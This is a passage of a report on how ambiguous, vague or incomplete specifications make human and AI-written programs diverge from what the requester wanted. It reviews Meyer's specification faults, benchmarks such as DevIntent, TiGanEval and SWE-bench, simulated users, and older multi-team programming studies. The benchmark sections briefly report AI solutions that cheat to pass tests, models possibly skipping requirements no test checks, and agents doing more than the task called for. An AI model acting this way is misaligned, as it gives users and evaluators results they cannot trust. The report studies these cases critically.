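# Ambiguous specifications and divergence from intent when programming is delegated to people or AI

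## What a specification is and what it leaves open

Many people who need a program describe what they want and have another person or, often now, an AI model write it. The description is usually much shorter than the program and leaves some choices open. Whoever writes the code makes those choices, sometimes differently from how the person asking would have. Software engineers have had this problem for decades, but fewer people now look at the result. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes developers who accept AI-written code with little or no review and therefore never see the choices made in it.

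In this report, the delegator is the person who wants the program and gives the instructions. The collaborator is whoever writes the program, whether a person, a team or an AI. A coding agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code, run programs and report back. A specification is any statement of what a program should do, from one typed sentence to a formal document.

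*The role of formalism in system requirements (full version)* (2019) follows the field's usual practice of calling one property of a system "a requirement" and the whole collection "the requirements". But the delegator and the collaborator may have different collections in mind. The stated requirements are what the delegator's instructions contain or plainly entail. The true requirements are everything the program must satisfy to serve the delegator's purpose, whether or not the delegator knows it yet. The inferred requirements are the collaborator's working estimate of the true requirements, and the collaborator builds to this estimate. Divergence from intent means that what the delivered program does differs from the true requirements because of how the collaborator filled a gap, not because of a coding slip.

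### One sentence, two programs

Lahiri gives the example of a simple-looking request, "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list [1,2,3,2,4], one programmer might keep a single copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4]. Another might delete every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. Both are reasonable readings of the English and take one line of Python.

```python
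# Keep one copy of each number
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

# Delete every number that occurs more than once
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

The keep-one-copy version turns the list into the keys of a dictionary, which can hold each key only once, and then turns the keys back into a list. Lahiri presents this version as a language model's typical response. The delete-all version counts how often each number occurs in the original list and keeps those that occur once. Both programs run, and the request gives a reviewer no grounds to reject either one.

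A test, which pairs an input with the output the program should give for it, can separate them:

```python
assert remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 3, 4]
```

The delete-all version passes and the keep-one-copy version fails. The choice of input matters here. On [1,2,3] both versions return the list unchanged, so a test on that input would tell the delegator nothing about which program had arrived. (Visible tests are those the collaborator can see; hidden tests are those that someone keeps back to find out whether the program meets requirements nobody stated.)

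A postcondition is a checkable statement about a function's output that must hold for every permitted input. Lahiri gives one for the delete-all reading. Spelled out as two loops, it amounts to this:

```python
for item in result:
    assert numbers.count(item) == 1

for n in numbers:
    if numbers.count(n) == 1:
        assert n in result
```

The first loop checks that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list. The second checks that every number that occurs exactly once in the original appears in the result. Together they rule out [1,2,3,4]. They still accept [4,3,1], because neither loop checks order, and [1,1,3,4], because neither limits how often a number may appear in the result. If the delegator needs the numbers in their original order, even this much more exact statement omits that requirement.

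A formal specification is written in a mathematical or programming notation precise enough for a machine to check code against the specification. The two loops above are a small formal specification by this definition, even though they contain a gap.

### Kinds of gap

"Remove duplicates" is ambiguous because it has two or more distinct readings. "The page should load quickly" has only one reading, but it is vague because it doesn't define how fast is fast enough. An omission is something the instructions don't cover, such as whether `remove_duplicates` should alter the list it receives or return a new one. In a contradiction, two parts of the instructions cannot both hold, so the collaborator has to break one of them. *The Anatomy of Requirements* (2019) reports a surprising number of contradictions in working requirements documents and attributes them to the documents being written over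 long periods by many people.

These kinds differ in how easily a reader can find them. As *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) explains, ISO 29148, an international standard for requirements, treats unambiguity as a quality of a single requirement, but completeness and consistency as qualities of the whole set. A reader can spot a vague or ambiguous sentence by reading it alone. *NALABS* (2022) describes software that searches for suspicious wording, including "as possible" and words that give developers latitude by making something optional. Omissions and contradictions are harder to find, because an omission leaves no words to search for and a contradiction is visible only to someone who compares the two passages.

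Omissions also appear to do more harm than ambiguities, at least to coding agents. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 computer tasks, each written in a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete instruction was to give a precise count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version called for a suitable summary, and the version with the goal missing named the file but not what to produce from it. Across 20,160 runs, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints alike.

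The same experiment shows that agents can finish a task without keeping to the intended constraints. When the constraints were unclear or absent, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that kept to the intended constraints fell by 73 points. Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 points, but nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not having finished.

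### Meyer's seven faults

An older catalogue, in Meyer (1985), covers faults of writing as well as gaps. It lists seven faults common in industrial requirements documents and appears in his thesis, *Etapes sur le chemin du genie logiciel*, which contains his article "On Formalism in Specifications". People had told Meyer that English specifications were fine if the writer took care, so he looked for one written by careful people and found it in the history of a toy problem.

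Peter Naur, a computer scientist, published the problem in 1969. The program receives a text of words separated by blanks or newline characters and has to rearrange it into lines. It may break a line only at an existing blank or newline, and it must fit as much as possible on each line without exceeding a fixed limit of MAXPOS characters. Naur supplied a program and a proof that it met this description. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart later found seven errors in the program, which they attributed partly to the description. They published a corrected description about four times as long, then revised it. Meyer checked the revised text and found every fault on his list except wishful thinking. The example of wishful thinking below comes from Naumchev's *Object-oriented requirements* (2019), which applies the list to an encyclopedia entry on the 24-hour clock.

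| Fault | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Words that carry no information about the problem | "Nonempty sequence" and, one line later, "one or more" characters, for the same thing |
| Silence | A feature of the problem that no part of the text covers | A variable called Alarm becomes TRUE after an error; the text gives it no value otherwise |
| Overspecification | Words about a possible solution instead of the problem | A special end-of-text character, there to suit one programming language |
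| Contradiction | Passages that define a feature in incompatible ways | The input ends with the end-of-text character, yet may have a "trailing" break |
| Ambiguity | Words that allow at least two readings of a feature | "As many words as possible" on each line |
| Forward reference | Use of a feature before the text defines it | The end-of-text character appears three times before its definition |
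| Wishful thinking | A definition against which nobody could realistically check a program | Numbers under 10 "usually" have a zero in front |

The ambiguity is easy to miss. With a limit of ten characters per line, the words WHO WHAT WHEN fit on two lines in two ways, because WHAT can go on either line. Meyer suspected that Goodenough and Gerhart had assumed a program would work from left to right and fill the earlier line first.

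The revised text also defines a line incorrectly, as whatever lies between successive newline characters, which leaves out the first and last lines of any text. Under this definition, an output with no newlines has no lines, so it can be any length without breaking the length limit. No programmer would build a program that way, but Meyer worried about large documents that pass to people with less shared background, and about computers, which take a faulty specification more literally than any human referee.

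Of the faults on the list, silence, ambiguity and contradiction leave gaps, and wishful thinking comes close to vagueness. Noise and forward references mostly waste the reader's attention. Overspecification fixes something the delegator had no reason to fix. In this case the program required a special end marker in its input but did not put one in its output, so a second program with the same requirement could not read that output.

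People also disagree about what counts as a fault. Meyer used "remorse" for a restriction that appears long after the text introduces the thing it restricts, and he classed it as noise. acolyer (2016) objected in *On formalism in specifications*, a blog commentary on Meyer's article, that remorse does carry information, only in the wrong place, which would make it an eighth fault.

### Three sources of a gap

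Repairing the wording takes more than classifying it. It helps to know how the gap arose, which can happen in three ways.

The delegator may have had a settled intention but stated it unclearly. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, calls this encoding ambiguity, in which a meaning is put into a form that permits another reading. It is easy to resolve by putting the readings side by side, and one worked example is often enough. For instance, a delegator who wanted [1,3,4] will see at once that [1,2,3,4] is wrong.

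The delegator may also have known the requirement and left it out, typically because it seemed too obvious to mention. Meyer observed that silences often concern things that are plain to specialists close to the customer and obscure to everyone else. One of his examples is the newline, which programmers on one family of machines thought of as an ordinary character. Programmers on IBM systems worked with files made of separate records and would have had trouble understanding the specification at all. Abbaschian imagines a higher-stakes case, in which a head of state tells an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry but does not specify whether to prepare an action or carry it out, because the difference seems obvious to the speaker. The assistant picks the more consequential reading. Rewording the text would not have helped in either case, because the necessary fact was missing from it.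 A collaborator could still find that fact by consulting the delegator, the habits of the trade or the project's files.

A specification may also leave something open because the delegator did not know what they wanted. They may never have considered the case, or they may have been unable to form a view before seeing the program work. Asking them may still help, but only by prompting them to make a new decision, and some decisions have to wait until there is a program to try. Meyer argues for mathematical notation partly because writing a description formally makes the writer face questions they could overlook when writing informally.

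A collaborator reading a specification can't tell whether the delegator left out a requirement or doesn't know it yet. Naur gave no rule for several blanks in a row. He may have had one in mind, or he may never have pictured such a text, and his wording doesn't show which. A collaborator who assumes that the delegator has an answer may press for one and get an improvised reply. If the collaborator instead assumes there is no answer, they may invent something that a single question would have corrected.

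### What a collaborator can do at a gap

A collaborator who notices a gap has four main options: follow convention, guess, look in the project, or ask. Following convention means doing what most programmers would do there, which works well for delegators whose needs are ordinary. Guessing means choosing a reading without a convention to support it. Looking in the project means reading the surrounding code, tests and documents for evidence, for instance to see whether the code that calls `remove_duplicates` expects to find the 2. Asking means putting a clarifying question to the delegator before or during the work.

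Asking, following convention and guessing can overlap. In *ClarEval* (2026), a set of deliberately blurred coding tasks, the agent is instructed not to guess when the user's intent is unclear. If it then asks about something the prepared answers don't cover, it is told that there are no specific requirements and that it should follow standard best practices, so asking leads back to convention. It is also hard to tell from finished code whether its author followed convention or guessed, because the code rarely records why the author chose one reading. According to Lahiri, a language model resolves an ambiguity by matching patterns in its training data. This resembles following convention, but nothing connects the pattern to the particular delegator.

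A collaborator can also decline or put off the work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers 69 families of tasks in running and deploying software, and separates agents that asked, refused, deferred or produced nothing from those that went ahead. Agents that went ahead could fail either by acting on the wrong target or by doing more than the task called for. A collaborator's response depends largely on whether they notice the gap in the specification. Someone who sees only one reading of "remove duplicates" doesn't know there is a choice to make.

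### Divergence, bugs and disobedience

A delegated program can be wrong in three ways. It has a plain bug if the collaborator meant to keep one copy of each number but the code drops the last item and returns [1,2,3], which is wrong under either reading. The collaborator has disobeyed a clear instruction if the delegator wrote "delete every number that occurs more than once" and the collaborator chose to keep one copy anyway. The program diverges from intent if the delegator wrote only "remove duplicates", wanted [1,3,4] and received [1,2,3,4], because it meets the stated requirements but not the ones the delegator had in mind.

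The boundary between a bug and divergence is not always this clear, because calling something a bug assumes that the program breaks a requirement. Goodenough and Gerhart counted the treatment of repeated blanks among Naur's seven errors, but his description had no rule for them, so in the terms used here it is closer to divergence. They also objected that his program never stopped unless it met a word too long to fit. Meyer thought this behaviour could be defended, since a program that drives a printer, for example, can reasonably run forever. In Meyer's view, Naur's fault was that he had not described the program that way.

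There are four main views on how to handle gaps in a specification. The first is that the delegator should write the specification out before anyone writes code, to close the gaps while changes are still easy. The second is that delegators find out what they want by building, so the collaborator should produce something early for them to react to. The third is that the collaborator should ask the delegator wherever the instructions leave open a choice that matters. The fourth is that the collaborator should infer what the delegator needs from the request, the project and the delegator's evident purpose, and build that.

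## How divergence from intent is measured

To choose between these views, it helps to know how often collaborators diverge from intent and what reduces that divergence. Nobody has a complete list of a program's true requirements to check it against, so researchers use substitutes. They may write the missing requirements themselves and keep them as hidden tests, or compare programs written from more and less detailed descriptions. They may also check whether several readers interpret the same description differently, or search records of real projects for what delegators asked for later.

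### Hidden tests

Suppose a delegator wants `remove_duplicates` to delete every number that appears more than once, but writes only "remove duplicates" and provides one visible test, which checks that [1,2,3] comes back unchanged. A hidden test checks that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,3,4]. A model writes five programs. One crashes on the visible test. Three pass it but fail the hidden test because they keep one copy of each number. One passes both tests.

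*DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) defines the Intent Violation Rate as the share of programs that fail at least one hidden test, among those that pass every visible test. Here it is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The crashed program doesn't count because the rate covers only programs that a delegator relying on the visible test would have accepted.

For a set of problems, they average each problem's rate. If five programs for a second problem passed every test, its rate would be 0 and the average 37.5%, although only three of the nine accepted programs (33.3%) violated the intent. A third problem on which no program passed the visible test would not count toward the average.

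The study used 49 problems from HumanEval+, a public collection of small Python exercises. For each problem, the researchers wrote a full description, removed some of its constraints by hand, and turned each removed constraint into a hidden test. The models saw only the shortened description and one visible test. In one exercise, the shortened description asked for the unique elements of a list, and the hidden test checked that they were in ascending order. Such tests are easy to get wrong, and 11 of the 49 problems had faults at first. In some of these, a program could pass the visible test only by guessing a hidden constraint. The researchers repaired the faults and confirmed that a correct reference program passed every test.

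Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five programs per problem. Sonnet's programs passed the visible test 94.3% of the time and had an Intent Violation Rate of 54.5%. GPT-4.1's programs passed 92.7% of the time and had a violation rate of 63.5%. The study used so few problems that the margins on the violation rates (40.4 to 68.1% for Sonnet, 50.0 to 76.5% for GPT-4.1) are too wide to rank the two models. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

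On 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Sonnet and 42 of the 46 for GPT-4.1, either all of the accepted programs violated the hidden constraints or none did. Random bugs can also make a program fail a hidden test, but they would have produced many more problems with mixed results.

It is less clear that the hidden constraints were anyone's intent. No delegator needed these programs, and one annotator decided what each should do. In one problem, the shortened description was to swap the case of each letter in a string, and the removed constraint was that a string without letters should be reversed. None of the five programs did this, and presumably no human programmer would have either. In another problem, the removed constraint was that a number's prime factors should be in ascending order. Every program from both models met it, because the usual way of finding factors produces them in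 that order.

So the rate depends heavily on what the researchers choose to remove. It would fall towards zero if they removed only conventional requirements and rise towards 100% if they removed only arbitrary ones. Haing and colleagues describe the rate as a relative diagnostic. It can compare two collaborators on the same problems, but 54.5% is not an estimate of how often delegated code goes wrong. Hidden tests also miss any requirement their writer didn't think of.

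### Full and partial instructions

In a paired design, the same collaborator does the same task from a full specification and from a partial one, and both results go through the same tests. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks with the full version and 50 with the partial version, the missing information lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points. The full version is needed because an agent can fail even when the instructions spell everything out, and hidden tests alone don't show whether a gap in the specification caused the failure.

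The AM-Bench experiment described earlier worked this way, with six incomplete versions of each task. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a stricter comparison for their benchmark, TiGanEval. Only the first instruction and what the user giving it knows differ between conditions, while the project, tools and tests stay the same. Eight strong models had first-attempt completion rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. The Ambig-SWE benchmark also has a full-specification condition, and its agents can recover missing information by asking for it.

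A small difference between the conditions can be misleading if a model does poorly in both. Gemma-4-31B, a much weaker model, lost only 1.6 points on TiGanEval because it had completed only 1.6% of the tasks from the full specification. Chance also affects the results, but only slightly in this case. When Liu and colleagues ran two models three times each, the share of requirements met had a standard deviation of at most 4.3 points between runs, whereas those models lost 29 and 41 points between the conditions.

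The subtraction may still overstate the effect of the gap, because a full specification does more than convey intent. A list of five requirements also breaks the work into parts and hints at which files matter. An agent might guess the intent correctly from the partial version and still do worse without that help. As with hidden tests, researchers decide what to leave out. In TiGanEval, the partial instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of tasks and never more than two, so the gap is large by design.

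### Comparing independent readings

*Exploring Requirements* (1989), by Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg, describes the ambiguity poll, a method that needs no answer key. Several people read a requirement and, without conferring, each estimates a number, such as the speed, size or cost of the result. The pollster compares the highest and lowest estimates, then interviews the people who gave them.

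For "remove duplicates", the question could be how many numbers the program will return for [5,5,5,5]. Someone who expects it to keep one copy answers 1, and someone who expects it to delete every repeated number answers 0. The spread of answers shows only that they disagree, but the interview can reveal that one takes "duplicates" to mean the extra copies and the other takes it to mean every number that has a copy. The question has to be one that the two readings answer differently, since everyone would answer 3 for [1,2,3]. On questions about cost or time, people who read the text the same way may still give different answers because some are more optimistic.

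With a language model, a researcher can draw many programs from one prompt, run them all on the same inputs, and group those that return the same outputs. Ten programs for "remove duplicates" might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Programs | Output for [1,2,3] | Output for [1,2,3,2,4] | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3,4] | Keep the first copy |
| 2 | [1,2,3] | [1,3,4] | Delete every repeated number |
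| 1 | [1,2,3] | [1,3,2,4] | Keep the last copy |

All ten programs give the same output on the first input, but they split into three groups on the second. Of the 45 possible pairs, 23 disagree on the second input, so two programs drawn at random would differ about half the time. The delegator can look at the three outputs and pick one without reading any code. Some groups will be of no interest, though, because a program may form its own group through a bug or a difference the delegator doesn't care about.

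A bigger weakness is that programs can agree on a wrong reading, so while disagreement is good evidence of a gap in the request, agreement is only weak evidence that there isn't one. If a model always keeps one copy, ten attempts produce ten matching programs and the request looks clear. The DevIntent results suggest that this is common, because repeated programs from one model nearly always agreed on whether to meet the hidden constraints. Sampling would have given little warning on the problems where every program was wrong. People can also all miss the same problem. A poll of programmers who all thought of the newline as an ordinary character would not have revealed the difficulty that Meyer saw for programmers on IBM systems.

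### Records of real sessions

The methods so far mostly rely on descriptions that researchers wrote or cut down. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, instead collected what developers typed during their own work. Their dataset has almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects, including over 229,000 user messages. The developers had installed a tool that records each session and links it to the code they kept.

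In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in 50.2% of their messages. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The first figure is an imperfect measure of divergence because pushback includes reports that something doesn't work, many of which will concern plain bugs. Users may also push back because the agent disobeyed a clear instruction or because they have changed their mind. The figure also misses cases where users never notice how the agent filled a gap.

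Liu and colleagues looked for gaps more directly. They drew 100 SWE-chat sessions at random, averaging about 17 user turns each, and had people annotate them in two stages. The annotators first judged whether the opening instruction covered every requirement that later proved necessary, and in 56% of sessions it did not. For those sessions, they then examined the later messages that added or changed a requirement, leaving out messages such as "continue". They judged that the agent could reasonably have inferred 52% of these requirements before the user stated them.

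The share of requirements that an agent could have inferred from the project at the start is probably lower than 52%. The paper's abstract describes the requirements in that 52% as inferable from the project, but the annotators could count anything that had already happened in the session, including error messages and the results of the agent's own work, so some may have been impossible to infer when the user typed the first instruction. The annotators also judged with hindsight, and a requirement looks more obvious once someone has stated it.

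The 56% figure comes from a sample of 100, which leaves a margin of about ten points either way. The count misses requirements that no user ever raised, which lowers it, and may include changes of mind, which would raise it. Some opening messages may also not have been written by the user. *RealSWE* (2026) filtered an earlier SWE-chat release down to a set of first requests, and more than half were text from an agent or a tool, recorded as the user's. Even so, the figure implies that 44% of opening instructions needed nothing added, which makes TiGanEval's partial instructions seem unusually incomplete.

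These developers are also unusual among people who delegate programming. They write code, work on public projects and chose to have their sessions logged, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on a wider pool of 20,574 sessions, most of them chat histories found by searching GitHub, but these also come from people who program in public. Someone who can't read code might leave more out of their instructions and miss more of the places where the result differs from what they wanted.

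### When the tests misstate the intent

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, also uses hidden tests to score them. Its tasks come from resolved problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code, and its change must pass the tests that accompanied the original human fix. Those tests reflect what one programmer did about the report, which may not be what the person who filed it asked for.

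OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of these problems. They flagged 38.3% for descriptions too incomplete to test fairly and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI acknowledges that these figures are on the high side, because three developers labelled each problem and it kept the harshest label.

One of its examples comes from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user reported that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The developers decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test requires a warning about this in the exact words they settled on in a discussion the agent can't see. An agent that made the setting work would have failed, though that is a sensible response to the report.

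OpenAI kept 500 problems that had passed the review and called the set SWE-bench Verified. In 2026 it stopped using that set as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set.

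In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so an otherwise correct solution failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one original fix addressed three reports about the algebra library SymPy, but the benchmark's description was based on only one of them.

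OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. On one problem from the web framework Django, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. In the benchmark score, this recall would look like inferring an unstated requirement.

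OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In that audit, AI agents with access to the project helped separate descriptions that nearby code could clarify from those where the missing requirement could not be found in the project. This check is useful for any study of gaps in specifications, because a description that looks incomplete on its own can be clear enough to someone who has the project open.

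Tests mismeasure divergence when they are so strict that they reject acceptable work, or so weak that they accept work that diverges from intent. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for tests that are too weak. Its system gives an AI agent a solution that has passed a benchmark's tests. The agent compares the solution with the task description, looks for a requirement it may have missed, and writes a new test for that requirement. The system keeps the test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the audited solution fails it. A second agent then checks that the task description requires the behaviour being tested.

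The system rejected 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing solutions from five benchmarks. It rejected 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, which uses tests written from scratch to avoid this weakness. Some of these rejections are not cases of divergence, because the solution broke an explicit requirement or cheated. One cheating solution cut the end off a compressed file to make it smaller than another.

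When a description only implied a requirement, Yao and colleagues used the models to judge whether the description was ambiguous. If more than half of the models usually skipped the requirement, the researchers blamed the description rather than the solution. One task, for example, called for writing output to a named file but didn't make clear what should happen if the name contained a colon. The reference solution handled this case, but many of the others did not. The researchers acknowledge that the models may share a misreading, or may recognise a requirement and skip it because no test checks for it. The system also can't catch a requirement that the reference solution misses.

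### How far to trust simulated users

Some experiments need a delegator who can answer questions or react to a draft, and recruiting people for every run is expensive. Researchers often use a simulated user instead, an AI model that plays the delegator and responds using only the information its script allows. TiGanEval and many of the experiments on clarifying questions use one.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks that normally use a simulated customer, and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, giving complete information early, showing little real uncertainty and seldom objecting when the agent made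 a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The same faults would distort a study of gaps in programming specifications, although these tasks did not involve programming. If a simulated user volunteers every requirement, the agent never has to deal with a gap, and if it never objects, divergence goes undetected.

Results also depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent the same and varied the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Two experiments with different simulated users are therefore hard to compare, even if everything else matches.

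It is easier to make a simulated user follow its script than to make it behave like a real delegator. Liu and colleagues had TiGanEval's simulated user rewrite 30 of its messages five times each, and 96% of the 150 versions conveyed exactly what the user was supposed to know at that point. But the researchers note that their simulated user doesn't reproduce people who express only part of what they believe or bring up requirements bit by bit.

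Checks on the quality of simulated users have also been unreliable. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or stating all requirements at the outset. The checks from four earlier studies caught at most six of the ten, and some overall scores favoured the users that approved broken work. The researchers' new checks caught all ten, but they had also chosen the faults themselves. They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had made apps, games and other things with an agent. The simulator that ranked agents best was not the one that behaved most like the real users.

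None of the four earlier sets of checks detected a simulated user that favoured one agent over the others. Using the same simulator throughout an experiment doesn't remove this bias. A large difference between two ways of instructing the same agent is more reliable evidence, because bias towards that agent would affect both results. There is not yet a good substitute for testing with people to measure how often delegators would answer a question well or notice that a program isn't what they wanted.

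## What happens when people program from someone else's specification

Long before AI models could write code, researchers had several people program from the same description. These studies show how much competent people differ when they work from the same text, and how much of that difference they resolve by talking to the person who delegated the work.

### One specification, four companies

In 2003 the software engineering department at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway needed a web-based system to track its empirical studies. It sent an 11-page specification to 81 consultancy companies, received 35 bids, and hired four of the bidders to each build the whole system separately. *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, 2009) compares the bids, the projects and the finished systems.

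The researchers kept the circumstances as similar as they could. Each team had a project manager and two developers with at least three years of training and three years of industrial experience. All four teams used Java and similar tools, worked in parallel, and dealt with the same two people at Simula, mostly by email and through an issue tracker. The companies thought the requirements were well specified. They learned only at the contract meetings that three other companies would build the same system.

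Anda and colleagues divided the average of each quantity by its standard deviation so that they could compare quantities as different as prices and defects. They called reproducibility low if the result was below 2.5 and high if it was 7 or more. They chose these cut-offs by judgement because they knew of no earlier study like theirs. The first three rows of the table describe the bids, and the rest describe the four projects.

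| Property | Reproducibility | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Low | The standard deviation was about two thirds of the average |
| Planned schedule | Low | It had no relation to the price |
| Planned process | Medium | This is the emphasis each bidder put on analysis and design |
| Client's effort | Medium | 85 to 155 hours |
| Time to delivery | High | 65 days for the fastest company, 79 or more for the others |
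| Overrun | Low | All four were late, one of them by 58% |
| Reliability | Low | Defects in use, weighted by severity, ranged from 10 to 31 |
| Usability | High | Scores ranged from 84 to 117 |
| Maintainability | Low | Two experts rated two systems good and two poor |

Bids for Norwegian road-building projects of about the same price varied less than a third as much. Usability was rated high, but the figure works out at about 5.9, which is medium by the researchers' own cut-offs. Systems with similar totals also differed on individual tasks. The cheapest company's system scored very badly on one of the three tasks that test users tried and very well on the other two.

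The specification described the system's functions in detail and stated that the interface should resemble Simula's existing web system. It contained less about reliability and maintainability, the qualities on which the four systems differed most. Anda and colleagues recommend including requirements for these qualities in the call for tender. With only four companies, the pattern could be a coincidence, but one would expect it if programmers follow the specification where it is specific and their own habits elsewhere.

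The study can't show how often the companies initially misread a functional requirement. Simula tested every system until it had the required functions, so Anda and colleagues expected only minor differences in functionality and didn't compare the systems on it.

One company seems to have designed its system around a requirement that Simula didn't have. It took its design method from a textbook, and two outside experts found the resulting system too complex for the application Simula had ordered. Anda and colleagues suspect the company thought Simula expected such a method, although Simula had encouraged it to use whatever suited the project. The developers may also have applied the method too rigidly.

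Half of the 35 bidders had bid once before, on a less complete specification. Their new bids varied less than those of the first-time bidders. This may mean that collaborators converge when they see a problem a second time with a fuller description, but the repeat bidders had also taken part in an earlier study and may have differed in other ways.

### What the higher price bought

The most expensive of the four companies charged about 56,000 euros, 6.4 times as much as the cheapest. But Simula, the client, spent 155 staff hours clarifying requirements, testing and installing the system for the cheapest company's project, compared with 85 to 108 hours on each of the others. At 60 euros an hour, which Anda and colleagues considered a reasonable internal cost, those 155 hours come to 9,300 euros, slightly more than the company's own price. Including the client's time, the most expensive system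 cost 3.4 times as much as the cheapest.

Paying more did not reliably buy a better system. The cheapest company spent the least effort on analysis, design and testing, and delivered the least reliable system. The two experts had rated its code as hard to maintain, but in a later experiment it was the easiest of the four to maintain because there was so little of it. The second-cheapest company had the best quality on average, but it ran 58% over schedule, and its project manager was tempted to cancel the project to avoid losing more money. The third-cheapest company, which used the textbook method, produced the most reliable system, but its excess code made it hard to maintain. The most expensive company delivered soonest, with very little overrun. Its developers worked full-time in one room, while those at the other companies mostly worked on the project part-time.

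Differences in the developers' skill don't seem to explain these results. The developers took practical tests in Java and software design, and their scores had no clear relation to the projects' outcomes. The client's skill may have mattered more. Simula's project manager had ten years of industrial experience and its user representative had five, and the cheapest project relied heavily on both. A less competent client might have ended up with a failed project for the same price.

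The specification also left the companies to decide what to favour when speed, cost and quality conflicted. In *Goals and Performance in Computer Programming* (1974), Gerald Weinberg and Edward Schulman tested how much such priorities matter by giving five teams the same problem but telling each to optimise something different: memory use, clear output, readable code, a short program or a short programming time. Four teams came first on their own goal and the fifth came second, but no team did well on all five. With only one team per goal, some of the differences may reflect who was on which team, but it is unlikely that four teams would have come first on their assigned goal if they had ignored it.

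Programmers can therefore often deliver a quality when they know the delegator wants it, but may sacrifice it when they don't know. A delegator who cared about memory use but never mentioned it could have received any of the five programs, and most would have been disappointing even though each team had done what it was told.

### Independent programmers make the same mistakes

Comparing several programs reveals a gap in their specification only if the programmers fill it differently. N-version programming, a technique for critical systems, relies on a similar assumption. Several teams write the same program, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. This improves reliability only if the versions seldom fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether the versions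 fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it with each other. They emailed their questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

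Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically sound but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and handled only one of the two cases. Different training doesn't prevent such overlaps, since the shared faults involved students from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer also shared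 several faults with others.

These are plain bugs, and Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity or any other defect in the specification. They had rewritten the text to remove unexpected ambiguities found in an earlier experiment with the same problem. The result shows that people who work separately can agree and still be wrong because they find the same parts of a problem difficult, but it doesn't prove that they misread a specification in the same way. Shared habits probably also lead readers to fill gaps in similar ways. If so, a second programmer would often choose the same interpretation as the first.

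Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had misdescribed it. The four Norwegian systems shared fewer defects, with only one appearing in two of them. But their users reported few defects overall, and ordinary use is a much weaker test than a million random inputs.

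The main objection to writing many versions of a program used to be cost. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions written from one specification, now that language models write programs cheaply. The DevIntent results suggest that versions from a single model may be even less independent than the students' programs.

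### How much harm ambiguity does

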